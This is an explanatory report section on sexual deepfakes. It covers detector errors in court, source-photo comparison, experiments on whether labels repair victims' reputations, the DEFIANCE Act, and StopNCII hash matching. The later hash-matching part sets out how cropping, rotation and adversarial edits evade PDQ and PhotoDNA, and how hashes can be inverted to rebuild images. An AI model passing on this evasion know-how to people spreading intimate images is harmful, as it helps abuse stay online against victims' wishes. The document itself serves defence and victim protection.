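The effect of a detector's mistake in court depends on the charge. Mai and colleagues note that the intimate-image offences in England and Wales apply equally to real and synthetic pictures of adults, so a prosecutor does not have to prove which kind a picture is. The distinction matters more in American law on child abuse images. In 2002 the Supreme Court held, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, that the Constitution protects purely synthetic imagery unless it is obscene or depicts an actual, identifiable child. A defendant with pictures of a real child whom investigators cannot identify therefore has a reason to call them synthetic, and a detector that wrongly labelled them synthetic would support his claim. The error rates in the table are all far too high for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

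### The photograph the fake came from

A detector bases its score on how generated images in general tend to look, and a defence lawyer can attack that score by asking what images the detector learned from and how often it is wrong. The original photograph is evidence about the particular image. If the fake matches a clothed picture down to the stray hairs, one must have come from the other, because undressing would have moved the person's body and hair. A manager or a juror can see the match by putting the two side by side, without trusting a company's software, and it remains visible after compression that would confuse a detector.

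Yu and colleagues document two cases in which the original photograph revealed an edit that detectors did not reliably identify. In one, someone had added luxury-brand clothes and logos to a photograph of Australian ministers, and 22 of the 24 detectors classified the result as real. AAP FactCheck, an Australian fact-checking service, exposed the edit by finding the original press photograph. In the other, someone submitted an edited photograph of a shopfront as proof that a fire hazard was gone. The original showed two parked vehicles that the edit had removed, and none of the 24 detectors classified both pictures correctly.

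Neither picture was intimate, but the source of a nudified image may be just as easy to find. On X, the woman's photograph usually appears above Grok's reply, and the AI model that Fontana and colleagues used compared the two. When the researchers checked the model's output, missing originals were one cause of disagreement. On 4chan, people post the clothed photograph when they request a fake, and Cui and colleagues found their 103 pairs in material they collected there. They also used face-recognition software to link requests to results. An investigator could find candidate originals the same way, but the software matches faces, so someone would still have to confirm that two pictures came from the same photograph.

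The perpetrator may claim that the clothed version is the edited one, but an earlier posting date or other pictures from the same day would usually refute this. Comparison with an original photo fails when the whole scene is generated. Hive's detector suits such images, and it accounted for 85% of the 4chan images flagged. Comparison works best on undress edits, which detectors tend to miss, so each method partly makes up for the other's weaknesses.

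The source of a face-swapped video is footage of the original performer, whose image was also used without permission. Finding it may mean searching pornography sites, which the victim should not have to do herself.

### When the picture is real

In the example, the detector also correctly classes 270 of the 300 genuine photographs as real. An employer or a parent could use any of these results to confirm that a private picture is authentic, which would harm the woman in it. A perfect detector would confirm all 300.

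A developer could build a tool that returns only "fake" or "no finding". This would avoid directly confirming that a woman's image is real, but people could still draw conclusions from the lack of a finding, as they could from a missing watermark. Those conclusions would expose her more as the tool helped more victims of fakes. If 600 of the 700 victims of fakes in the example could prove that their images were fake, 300 of the remaining 400 images would be real. People could then infer a 75% chance that the image of a woman without proof was real, up from 30% before the tool existed.

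Comparing the image with a source photograph carries less of this risk, because failing to find an original proves little. Limiting checks to the person shown and investigators would also help, although anyone with a copy of the image can already run it through a public detector.

### Whether fakes give victims of real leaks deniability

Widespread fakes arguably lead people to doubt real pictures too, which may make some victims of genuine leaks safer. Once everyone knows about nudify tools, a woman whose real photograph leaks can say that software made it. A former partner who threatens to publish such a photograph would then have less power over her.

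The reasoning has some support. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) shows that viewers who can only guess fall back on how common they think fakes are. That estimate should rise as nudify tools spread. Participants in Tan and colleagues' experiment also doubted genuine material, rejecting more than a third of the real photographs. Researchers call the use of such doubt to dismiss authentic recordings the "liar's dividend" and usually count it as a harm of deepfakes, but here it would benefit a victim.

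Nobody seems to have measured whether people believe victims who say a picture is fake, so the number who would benefit is unknown. Strangers and distant employers might believe them, but close friends may recognise a tattoo or a bedroom, and the former partner who took the picture knows it is real.

Deniability also doesn't reduce the harms that occur whether or not people believe an image is real. A woman who persuades her colleagues that a real picture is synthetic would still know that they had seen her body.

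She would also have to lie, perhaps for years. If she told her employer that the picture was fake and the police that her former partner took it, his lawyer could use the contradiction against her. In England and Wales she has less reason to tell the police that it is fake, since the offence is the same either way.

Perpetrators can use the same doubt. A man who filmed a sexual assault could say that AI made the recording, and a detector that wrongly flagged it would help him. Deniability also grows only as fakes become more common, which means more victims.

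## Whether being told an image is fake changes how its subject is judged

A surviving watermark or the original photograph may convince a woman's colleagues that software made a sexual image of her, but they may still treat her differently. Some researchers have asked the public how wrong it is to make a sexual fake that carries a label. Others have tested whether a warning stops a fake video from affecting opinions about the person it concerns, but they used confessions, accusations and political speeches instead of sexual images. No published experiment appears to have measured whether a label restores the standing of someone shown in a sexual fake.

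### Judging the act

Kugler and Pace surveyed a representative sample of American adults about deepfake videos made without the subject's consent (*Deepfake Privacy*, 2021). Participants rated the pornographic videos as extremely harmful, and an overwhelming majority wanted criminal penalties for their creators. Labelling these videos as fictional did not make them seem less wrongful, though labelling non-pornographic deepfakes made them seem substantially less wrongful. Participants were also more lenient when a non-pornographic video did not show something defamatory, such as illegal drug use.

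The contrast makes the result more convincing, because participants who overlooked the labels would not have changed their view of the non-pornographic videos either. Another possible explanation is that people rated the unlabelled pornographic videos near the top of the scale, so a label could have softened their view a little without changing the rating.

In one of two follow-up studies, participants judged making and sharing deepfake pornography to be as harmful as sharing authentic intimate images, and slightly more blameworthy. Kugler and Pace conclude that American courts should treat bans on these videos like bans on sharing authentic intimate images rather than like defamation law, which protects speech more strongly.

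Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *‘It’s still abuse’*, also found strong condemnation when they presented hypothetical cases to 7,231 people in Australia, Britain and the United States, apparently in the same RMIT survey that produced the 7% figure for victims. Respondents judged fakes of intimate partners more harshly than fakes of celebrities. They were less troubled by images made purely for personal use than by images meant for distribution, a distinction close to the line Keren-Paz draws for legal liability.

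Both surveys measure what people think of making and sharing the image, which may differ from what they think of the woman in it. A manager can want the man who made the image to go to prison and still hesitate to send the woman to meet a client. He may accept that the image is fake but worry that the client won't.

### A confession that viewers knew was fake

The best evidence on how people judge the person shown comes from three preregistered experiments on fake confessions in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026). The first introduced 175 Americans to a fictional local official, John Carter. Seventy-five of them watched a one-minute face-swapped video, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which he admitted taking a bribe. Before watching, they were warned that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake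 video". The other 100, the control group, saw a real recording in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words.

Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with zero labelled "impossible to say". The warned group averaged 0.87 and the control group −0.40. Clark and Lewandowsky also asked whether Carter was suitable for a public position, the closest these experiments come to a hiring decision. On the same scale, reversed so that higher scores meant less suitable, the warned group averaged 1.45 and the control group 0.13. The fake affected judgments of his suitability about as much as judgments of his guilt.

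The first experiment had no group that saw the deepfake without a warning, so it couldn't show how much the warning had helped. The second experiment, with 275 Americans in seven groups, included one. Other groups received only a general warning that deepfakes exist, or saw the real confession instead of the fake. The table gives each group's average guilt rating and the share who judged Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason.

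| Warning before the video | Fake confession | Real confession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 (87%) | 2.18 (90%) |
| Deepfakes exist | 0.73 (63%) | 1.49 (82%) |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 (47%) | 1.29 (66%) |

The control group, which again heard no confession, averaged −0.29, and 10% of its members judged Carter guilty from the video. If *U* is the average rating without a warning, *W* the rating with one and *C* the rating in the control group, the share of the video's influence that remains after the warning is

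*R* = (*W* − *C*) / (*U* − *C*).

For the specific warning, *R* is (0.62 + 0.29) / (2.14 + 0.29), or about 0.37, so a little over one third of the fake's effect remained after the warning. This estimate is rough because each of these groups had only 34 to 48 people.

The third experiment used an almost entirely different video. Its 223 British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confess that someone had seen her eating meat. An AI system had generated the fake version from three minutes of footage of an actor. The result was similar, with 88% of unwarned viewers of the fake relying on it to conclude that she had eaten meat, compared with 56% of warned viewers.

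In Clark and Lewandowsky's three experiments, 54%, 45% and 50% of the participants who accepted the warning that the video was a deepfake still used it to conclude that the person was guilty. But the researchers combined "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" answers, so some of these participants probably only suspected that the confession in the video was fake and had some reason to think it might be real.

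The fictional setting is another difficulty. Participants knew almost nothing else about Carter, and people watching a film judge its characters by what they do on screen, even though the story is invented. Some participants may have assumed they were meant to base their judgment on the video. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, but they found no sign in participants' written explanations that people were guessing the experiment's purpose.

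The warning carried little weight in those explanations. Of the people in the third experiment who saw the warning and judged the fake to be a deepfake, 80% pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect, and only 20% mentioned the warning. If viewers rely on visible flaws to confirm a label, labels may persuade fewer people as fakes improve. The warning seemed to come from the social media platform, and Clark and Lewandowsky suggest testing whether people trust other sources more, including the police and independent fact-checkers.

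The right-hand column of the table is relevant to women whose real photographs leak. When the researchers falsely warned people that the genuine confession was a deepfake, the average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.29. Claiming that something real is fake can somewhat reduce how guilty people think its subject is, at least when the claim seems to come from a platform.

### Stronger warnings and fact-checks

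*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 British participants, on whether a warning works better when viewers also have a reason to distrust the person speaking. Participants read about a hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake in which a woman claimed to have seen a local politician driving the car. Some of these viewers first saw a warning that the video was a deepfake and its content "likely to be false".

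In the first experiment, the researchers gave the witness either a British or an Indian accent, expecting British viewers to trust the Indian accent less. Viewers instead trusted the British accent less, perhaps because they were better at hearing something artificial in an accent they knew well. In the second, a narrator introduced her either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Viewers believed the socialite less, but the warning also had less effect in her case. Together, the warning and the attack on her character cut the video's effect on the politician's perceived guilt by only about half, compared with the video of the doctor shown without a warning.

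The politician in this study never appeared on screen, unlike a woman in a fake nude, but the researchers' explanation for the remaining influence may be relevant to her case. They think a correction leaves a gap in people's understanding of an event, and people keep using the false information until something else fills that gap. Viewers who had heard that the accusation was fake still didn't know who had been driving.

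If a woman can show the clothed photograph that a fake nude was made from, people learn both that the nude is fake and how it was made, which leaves a smaller gap in their understanding. In theory, the source photograph should repair her reputation better than a bare "AI-generated" label, though no one has tested that. Spearing and colleagues note that in earlier research, corrections often entirely removed the effect of false information on people's impressions of a person. They suspect that corrections worked better in those studies because the false information was less tied to a specific incident.

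Research on politicians gives less reason for optimism. In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues tested deepfakes on more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The American fake made Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the rioters who stormed the Capitol, according to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026). The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigration.

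Participants found the fakes much less believable than genuine speeches, yet thought less of both politicians after watching them. The drop was largest among the politicians' supporters. Fact-checks shown straight after the video lowered belief further but did not repair the politicians' reputations, and general advice on spotting false news had almost no effect. Belief and reputation seem to respond to different things, so a victim may still be judged for an image that people believe is fake.

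There are two reasons to be cautious about this finding. The negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week without further correction. The researchers had also chosen statements that contradicted everything the politicians stood for, so the videos may have provoked anger that a more ordinary fake would not. But recovery after one viewing may be little comfort to a woman whose picture keeps reappearing. American participants who saw the fake twice thought even less of Pelosi, although they didn't find the video more believable.

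### Labels that do lower belief

Larger studies of images show that labels have some effect. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified. Only some of the posts carried a label. After a distracting task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

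Labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.25 means that about 60% of people who saw no label believed the claim more than the typical person who saw one. The effect depended on the label's wording. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 and "manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, the largest drop, 0.34, came from labeling the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading.

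Labels did less to stop the posts from spreading. People's stated willingness to share fell by 0.15 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.11 in the other, and labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people would engage with a post. This is a poor sign for labeling sexual images, which people often share for reasons unrelated to believing them. The perpetrators in the Australian interviews, for example, treated their fakes as jokes among friends.

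These drops are hard to compare with the influence that remains. Wittenberg and colleagues showed every participant a post, so they had no control group from which to calculate *R*. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the specific warning lowered guilt ratings by 1.52 points and left them 0.91 points above the control group, so it removed more of the video's influence than it left. The remaining effect was 0.6 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of a label on belief that Wittenberg and colleagues found. The studies measured different things, but a small notice on a social media post probably does less than a warning that viewers must read before the video starts.

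Journalists may be better than platforms at limiting the damage from fakes. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed 2,085 people fakes about scandals over sex, corruption or prejudice. Fake videos substantially damaged reputations, while text-only fakes did not, and journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage. Hameleers and colleagues found no such repair, perhaps because their fakes were harder to believe. If few viewers believed a video, most of its harm must have come about in some other way, and a fact-check would have had little false belief to correct.

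### Blame and perceived harm

*Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, by Eaton, Scott and colleagues, reports a November 2024 experiment with 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant saw one full-frontal nude of a Black, East Asian or white woman or man. A graphic designer had made all six images from AI-generated faces and bodies so that no real person was exposed. The researchers told every participant that the image was AI-generated and asked them to imagine that someone had taken a clothed photograph from social media, undressed the person with an app and shared the result.

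Participants rated blame, responsibility and harm on scales from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They held the perpetrator strongly responsible, with averages above 4, but also put some blame on the victim. Americans gave victims an average blame rating of 2.58 for the image's creation and 2.71 for its sharing, while the British and Australian averages were between 2.26 and 2.35. For each act, two of the three blame questions were about the original clothed photograph, including whether victims gave up any right over what happened to it by posting it online.

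Viewers who know that a woman never posed nude can still blame her. They may question why she posted an ordinary picture of herself, rather than why she took a nude one.

Contrary to their expectations, Eaton and colleagues did not find that people blamed women more than men, or Black victims more than others. Participants thought women suffered more than men from the image's creation (4.17 against 4.04) and its sharing (4.22 against 4.07). Male participants saw less harm to victims than female participants did, by about a quarter of a point, and assigned slightly less responsibility to perpetrators. American participants saw less harm to a Black woman from the making of the image (3.78) than to an East Asian woman (4.05) or a white woman (4.11). Most of these differences are small.

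The paper reports no significant difference between men and women in how much they blamed victims. But its average scores for blame over sharing, 2.61 from men and 2.34 from women, differ enough to be significant in a sample of this size, so one score is probably a misprint. The correct score matters to a woman who works mostly with men.

Everyone in the experiment knew the image was fake. Without a comparison group that believed it was real, the experiment can't show whether knowing this changed anyone's view. The questions about harm also concern how much people think the victim suffers, and someone who pities a woman may still not want to work with her.

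### How far the other evidence carries over

In *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects*, 1,904 Americans saw a mock social media feed with an explicit, a private or a control image of a fictitious politician. Those who saw the explicit image trusted the politician less, thought them less competent and were less willing to vote for them. The damage was greater for male politicians than for female ones, contrary to the researchers' expectations. This may be because people more readily suspect that a nude of a female politician is fake, but that is a guess. The experiment varied the kind of image and the politician's gender, so it doesn't show how much of the damage a label would have undone.

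Warnings that an image or video is fake may, in one respect, work better for nudes than for confessions. An official in a faked confession may really have taken a bribe, so learning that the video is fake does not clear him. A fake nude mainly leads viewers to believe that the woman posed for it or that someone photographed her undressed, and they have no reason left to believe this once they accept that software generated the body.

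People who know a sexual image of a woman is fake may not draw conclusions about what she did, but they may still feel embarrassed around her or keep picturing the image when she speaks in a meeting. The politicians' reputations fell even among viewers who doubted the videos, which suggests that such reactions can persist without belief. Accounts from victims, such as the women Grok's users targeted, support this.

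The experiments also differ from a victim's situation in ways that could shift the result in either direction. Participants judged strangers after one viewing, while a victim's colleagues know her work and may discount the image for that reason, but they also see her every day. In the two confession and accusation studies, the warnings came before the video, whereas a victim usually learns of the image, and can deny it, only after other people have seen it.

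A credible label would probably repair part of a victim's standing, mostly the part damaged by the belief that she posed. The 37% that remained after viewers of Carter's confession received the specific warning can't be used as an estimate for her, because it could be too high for factual beliefs and too low for feelings.

### An experiment that would settle it

The missing study needs a sexual image, a label that only some participants see, and a measure of how people treat the person shown. Researchers could ask participants to assess a job applicant from a CV and a short work history. One group would see no intimate image. A second would come across a nude of the applicant in a mock feed, and a third would see the same nude with a notice that it was fake. A fourth would see the notice beside the clothed photograph the fake came from.

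All four groups would then say whether they would interview the applicant, what salary they would offer, and how much they would trust or want to work with them. The researchers should also ask whether participants believed the image was real and how they thought clients would react to it. The last question would identify managers who accept the label but expect clients not to. Asking the same questions again a week later would show whether the damage fades, as it did for Pelosi and Buma.

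Eaton and colleagues disclosed on the consent form that their images were fake, so nobody could take them for real. A new study could use pictures of adult models who had agreed to appear and to have their images altered, and warn participants on the consent form only that some images might be synthetic. The researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards, as Clark and Lewandowsky did. Comparing male and female applicants would double the number of groups.

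The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16 / *d*² people in each. If the unlabelled nude lowered the applicant's ratings by 0.4 standard deviations and the label undid two thirds of that, the remaining harm would be about 0.13 standard deviations. Detecting it would take about 900 people per group, or 7,200 for four groups and two genders. Wittenberg and colleagues recruited slightly more than that across their two experiments.

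If the labelled applicant did as well as the one with no image, *R* would be close to zero, and proof of fakery would greatly help victims looking for work. If *R* were close to one, the label would hardly help them, however many viewers believed it. If *R* were low only when the original photograph appeared beside the label, employers and schools would know what kind of evidence to look for.

### A label as a legal defence

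The U.S. Congress's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* would let people sue in federal court over sexual fakes of them that others knowingly made, shared, or solicited and received without their consent. It defines an intimate digital forgery as an image that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish from an authentic picture. On its own, that test would let a defendant argue that nobody could mistake a clearly labelled fake for a real photograph.

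A clause headed "Labels, disclosure, and context" rules out this argument. An image counts as a forgery even if a label, accompanying information or its setting implies that it isn't authentic. A realistic nude posted under a visible request to Grok would therefore qualify, but a crude drawing would not. It is less clear whether a court would count a realistic picture with absurd content, such as the slur on Al-Khatahtbeh's forehead.

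The bill's findings state flatly that labels do not mitigate the harm to the people depicted. Kugler and Pace's survey supports the view that labels don't excuse the act, and victims describe serious harm even from visibly fake images. But Taylor's manager thought the pages were her side business, and a credible notice could at least have prevented that mistake. The clause is justified without the bill's broader claim, because a man who labels a fake has still used the woman's likeness without her consent.

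The bill would also make the label matter less to a victim's damages. Instead of proving her actual losses, she could choose fixed damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She would not have to show that anyone had believed the image.

The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January 2026. According to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026), the bill was stalled in the House of Representatives on 17 November, when Hilton, who says more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, returned to Washington to press for a vote. It was still waiting there in early December, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), which tracks where members of Congress stand. Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again unless the House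 votes before this Congress adjourns.

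## Blocking copies with hash matching

Hash matching lets a platform block a sexual image without deciding whether it is fake, so the victim doesn't have to convince anyone that it is. But someone must have a copy of the image to start from, and the method finds only copies of that image, not new fakes of the same person.

### From the victim's device to the platform

StopNCII.org is the main service for adults. SWGfL, a British charity, developed it with Meta and runs it through its Revenge Porn Helpline. The site's *How StopNCII.org Works* and *FAQ* pages explain the process.

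A woman who finds a fake nude of herself saves the picture, opens the site and selects the file, along with up to 19 others. A program in her browser computes the hash on her device, and the site receives the hash but never the picture. She gets a case number and a PIN. StopNCII keeps no copy of either, so if she loses them she can no longer check the case or withdraw it.

StopNCII then sends the hash to its partner platforms, which look for matches, review them, and remove those that break their own policies on intimate images. Companies that join later also receive the hash. She can delete the picture from her phone once the hash exists.

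StopNCII protects videos less well than photographs. It hashes photographs with Meta's PDQ or Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which are perceptual hashes, but it hashes videos with MD5, a cryptographic hash that matches only identical files. A recompressed copy of a video therefore won't match. StopNCII suggests also hashing a few screenshots, since a video usually appears with a still thumbnail.

StopNCII's *FAQ* confirms that people can hash a synthetic image if it shows them nude or semi-nude and they have the file. Press accounts conflict on this. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* states that the service doesn't work for AI-generated images, while an earlier Engadget article, *Microsoft joins coalition to scrub revenge and deepfake porn from Bing*, states that it does.

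That condition still excludes some of the pictures Grok made. The lingerie images that Al-Khatahtbeh describes in her lawsuit would probably qualify, since StopNCII counts pictures of people in underwear as intimate. A picture edited only to remove her hijab would not, because StopNCII does not widen its criteria for culturally sensitive images. If the person in the picture is under 18, they need a different service, such as Take It Down, which the American National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs on the same principle.

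### How PDQ compares two pictures

Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced PDQ's release as free software. According to documentation for one version on pkg.go.dev, PDQ shrinks the picture, converts it to shades of grey, and blurs it down to 64 by 64 points. It then describes the result as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones (a dark left half and a bright right half, say) to finer ones, and keeps 256 of the broadest. Each pattern becomes one bit, 1 if its value is above the median and 0 otherwise.

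To compare two hashes *x* and *y*, the platform counts the places where they differ:

*d* = |*x*₁ − *y*₁| + |*x*₂ − *y*₂| + … + |*x*₂₅₆ − *y*₂₅₆|.

Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, report that PDQ's makers treat a distance of 30 or less as a confident match, while the developer documentation gives 31. The difference hardly matters, because the distance between the hashes of two clear pictures is always even, so both limits give the same matches. The distance is even because the median splits the patterns evenly, giving each hash 128 ones and 128 zeros.

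Suppose a chat app recompresses a fake nude whose hash StopNCII holds. The small pixel changes push two patterns above the median and two below it, so the copy's hash differs from the stored one in four places. That is well under the threshold of 31, so the platform finds the copy.

Now suppose another man takes the same holiday photograph and uses a tool that keeps the woman's face but generates a new pose and a different room. The two hashes differ in about 128 of their 256 bits, roughly what chance would produce, so they do not match. In *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2023) compared each of about a million Flickr photographs with 50 others and found that the PDQ hashes of unrelated pictures differed in half their bits on average, with a standard deviation of about eight bits.

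An undress edit that keeps the original pose and background is a harder case. Two such edits of one photograph share much of the same broad light and shade, so the distance between their hashes could be far below 128, and they might even match. The clothed original might match too, so a platform could flag the woman's own holiday picture until a reviewer looked at it. There seems to be no published measurement of the distance between two such edits, or between an edit and its original.

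When a new fake does not match, the victim has to find it and hash it separately.

### False matches in a large database

If the bits of unrelated hashes were as random as coin flips, two hashes would come within 31 bits of each other about once in 10³⁷ comparisons, and false matches would almost never happen. But the closest pair McKeown and Buchanan found differed by only ten bits, which chance cannot explain. The two pictures may have been near-identical shots of the same scene, since the researchers had removed only exact duplicates.

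Errors come mainly from images that look alike. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested many kinds of fingerprint and traced most false matches to near-copies in a product catalogue. Dalins and colleagues found that some PDQ bits were disproportionately 0 or 1, particularly in a collection of child abuse images. Intimate pictures of adults may also share broad layouts, such as a pale body in the middle of a darker room.

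The number of errors also grows with the database. If *f* is the chance that an innocent upload falsely matches any one hash, and *N* is the number of hashes, each upload produces on average

*E* = *f* × *N*

false matches. People had used StopNCII to hash two million images by November 2025. If *f* is one in ten million, *E* is 0.2. Assuming that the errors are independent, the chance that an innocent upload matches at least one hash is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. The table applies the same calculation to lower rates.

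| False-match rate per comparison | Expected false matches per upload | Innocent uploads flagged, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.2 | about 181,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.002 | about 2,000 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.00002 | about 20 |

Suppose that 100 copies of hashed images arrive among every million innocent uploads. With a false-match rate of one in ten million per comparison, reviewers would open about 1,800 innocent pictures for each abusive one, which no platform could sustain. With a rate of one in 100 billion, about five in six of the flagged pictures would be abusive. These rates are illustrative, since nobody appears to have published PDQ's false-match rate on intimate images.

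A platform can reduce false matches by tightening the threshold, but it will then miss more altered copies. Alternatively, it can keep a looser threshold and have people check the matches, which takes more staff and may leave an abusive picture online for longer.

### Copies that no longer match

Dalins and colleagues, from the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, tested PDQ on 225,887 images that police had identified as child abuse material in ten investigations. They altered each picture and compared its hash with the original's. PDQ matched 99.96% of the copies converted to another file format and nearly all of those shrunk to 256 pixels on the longer side. Adding a word in one corner usually changed fewer than 20 bits of the hash. Just over half of the copies with a large opaque logo no longer matched.

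Cropping less than 5% of a picture was enough to stop PDQ from matching it, and once about 20% had been removed, the hashes differed almost as much as those of unrelated pictures. Rotating a picture by more than about five degrees had a similar effect. The researchers also compared several rotated and mirrored versions of each hash, but for cropped pictures the closest version still differed by about 57 bits on average. To match these pictures, a platform would need a threshold near 60, which would produce many more false matches.

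Dalins and colleagues suggest treating cropping and rotation as deliberate evasion. That seems too harsh for intimate images, because people often trim screenshots without meaning to evade detection. StopNCII warns that a cropped or filtered copy may need its own hash. Victims cannot add pictures to an existing case, so they have to open a new case to submit that copy's hash.

Someone who wants to evade a match can also change a picture's hash without visibly changing the picture. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, tried this on 100 photographs with up to about 5,000 attempts each. No method evaded PDQ more than 1% of the time, but the best method evaded PhotoDNA 92% of the time. The PhotoDNA result seems at odds with their conclusion that all the hashes they tested were notably robust.

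They also cite an earlier team that beat PDQ 73% of the time with as many as eight million attempts, and they consider limits on attempts more realistic. That is doubtful for PDQ, because anyone can download the program and run it at home, where no platform counts the attempts. Most abusers won't bother, though, since cropping the picture is much easier.

Some newer hashes use neural networks, and researchers have found ways to harden them. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for eight such hashes that cut the success rate of attackers who knew the whole system from 98.6% to 11.8%. Half of the method alters a picture imperceptibly before its owner publishes it, which does not help a woman whose abuser published it first. The other half compares many slightly noisy versions of the two pictures being matched, and platforms could apply this half to pictures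 already in circulation. They would have to adopt a neural-network hash, however, because the researchers did not test the defence on PDQ.

### Rebuilding a picture from its hash

StopNCII never receives the victim's picture, but the hash it receives carries some information about the picture. In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on 1,000 celebrity portraits paired with their hashes, then used it to rebuild other portraits from hashes alone. Training took about 86 hours on a 2015 graphics card. The rebuilt faces often had the right hair colour and length, the right face shape and some of the background. The researchers thought PhotoDNA hashes gave the best likenesses.

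NCMEC's Take It Down service, which uses PDQ, told users that nobody could recreate an image from its hash. Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 to say that this was wrong and got no reply. They advise treating hashes almost as carefully as the images themselves.

The researchers' measurements for PDQ are less alarming than the rebuilt pictures. When they ran PDQ again on the faces rebuilt from its hashes, an average of 54.8% of the bits matched the original's hash. Unrelated pictures also agree on half their bits, so the gain over chance was less than five percentage points, though the researchers argue that even a score of about 50% means half of the image's features were right. Some of the gain may only reflect the similarity of celebrity portraits, since a generator that drew the same average face every time might also score above 50%. Other measures gave higher scores,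 and the evidence against PhotoDNA is stronger on all of them.

Madden and colleagues got a more reassuring result with a different program for reconstructing images from their hashes. It had some success with celebrity faces, but only from PhotoDNA hashes, and the people in the reconstructions were unrecognisable. It failed on a varied set of photographs. The researchers conclude that a hash reveals little about an image when the possible images are diverse.

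Every picture in the StopNCII database should be intimate, so the database lacks that diversity. An attacker who obtained the hashes could train a generator on nudes to rebuild the pictures. Hawkes and colleagues expect bodies to be as easy to rebuild as faces, but they did not test this. Learned hashes may also be easier to reverse than PDQ hashes. *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (2025) describes a method that rebuilds high-resolution images from learned hashes, so a platform that switched to them to catch more altered copies might be storing hashes that reveal more about the images.

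Madden and colleagues suggest randomly flipping a tenth of a hash's bits, which made their reconstructions of images from hashes much worse. For PDQ that is about 26 bits, most of the 31-bit difference allowed for a match. If adding a caption to a copy had changed ten bits, its hash would then differ by about 34 bits and would not match.

Hawkes and colleagues prefer private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would let a platform learn which of the submitted hashes it holds and nothing about the others. They found no existing protocol that suited a small list of victims' hashes, billions of platform images and a charity as intermediary. Plain set intersection also matches only identical hashes, while PDQ depends on matching similar ones.

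This risk is small for a woman whose fake image is already public, since anyone who wants it can already look for it. It matters more to someone who hashes a private photograph because a former partner has threatened to post it. Hawkes and colleagues advise submitting unpublished images only when there are serious reasons to expect their release, and such a threat is surely one.

### Who takes part, and what lies outside

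StopNCII's hashes help only on services that have joined. When Snap signed up, SWGfL named the existing partners as Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, OnlyFans, Reddit, Bumble and Aylo, the owner of Pornhub. SWGfL's *Microsoft Bing Becomes First Search Engine to Partner with StopNCII.org* announced the first search engine to join, and Google followed. UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) listed Bluesky, F2F.com and SafetyKit as further partners. A search engine that blocks a match makes the picture harder to find but leaves it on the site that hosts it.

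Private messages are the largest gap. StopNCII works only on public posts, and its *FAQ* explains that most messaging services use encryption, which prevents them from checking hashes. If a fake is circulating in a school year's group chat, a friend who sees it cannot submit it, because StopNCII accepts hashes only from the person shown. The friend would have to send the file to the victim, who could then submit its hash.

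Hash matching also can't block images on hostile sites, because the operators of a forum where men trade fakes have no reason to join the scheme. It can still keep the forum's pictures from spreading to Instagram or Reddit, where a victim's friends and colleagues are more likely to see them.

### Ofcom's rules

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, now expects many services to use hash matching. It brought this decision forward, ahead of other safety measures in a consultation that began in June 2025, and announced it on 18 May 2026. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) gives as reasons that intimate image abuse is widespread and apparently increasing, that AI tools are adding to it, and that the experience of companies already using hash matching suggests that it works. Ofcom wants services to use a database at least as good as StopNCII's.

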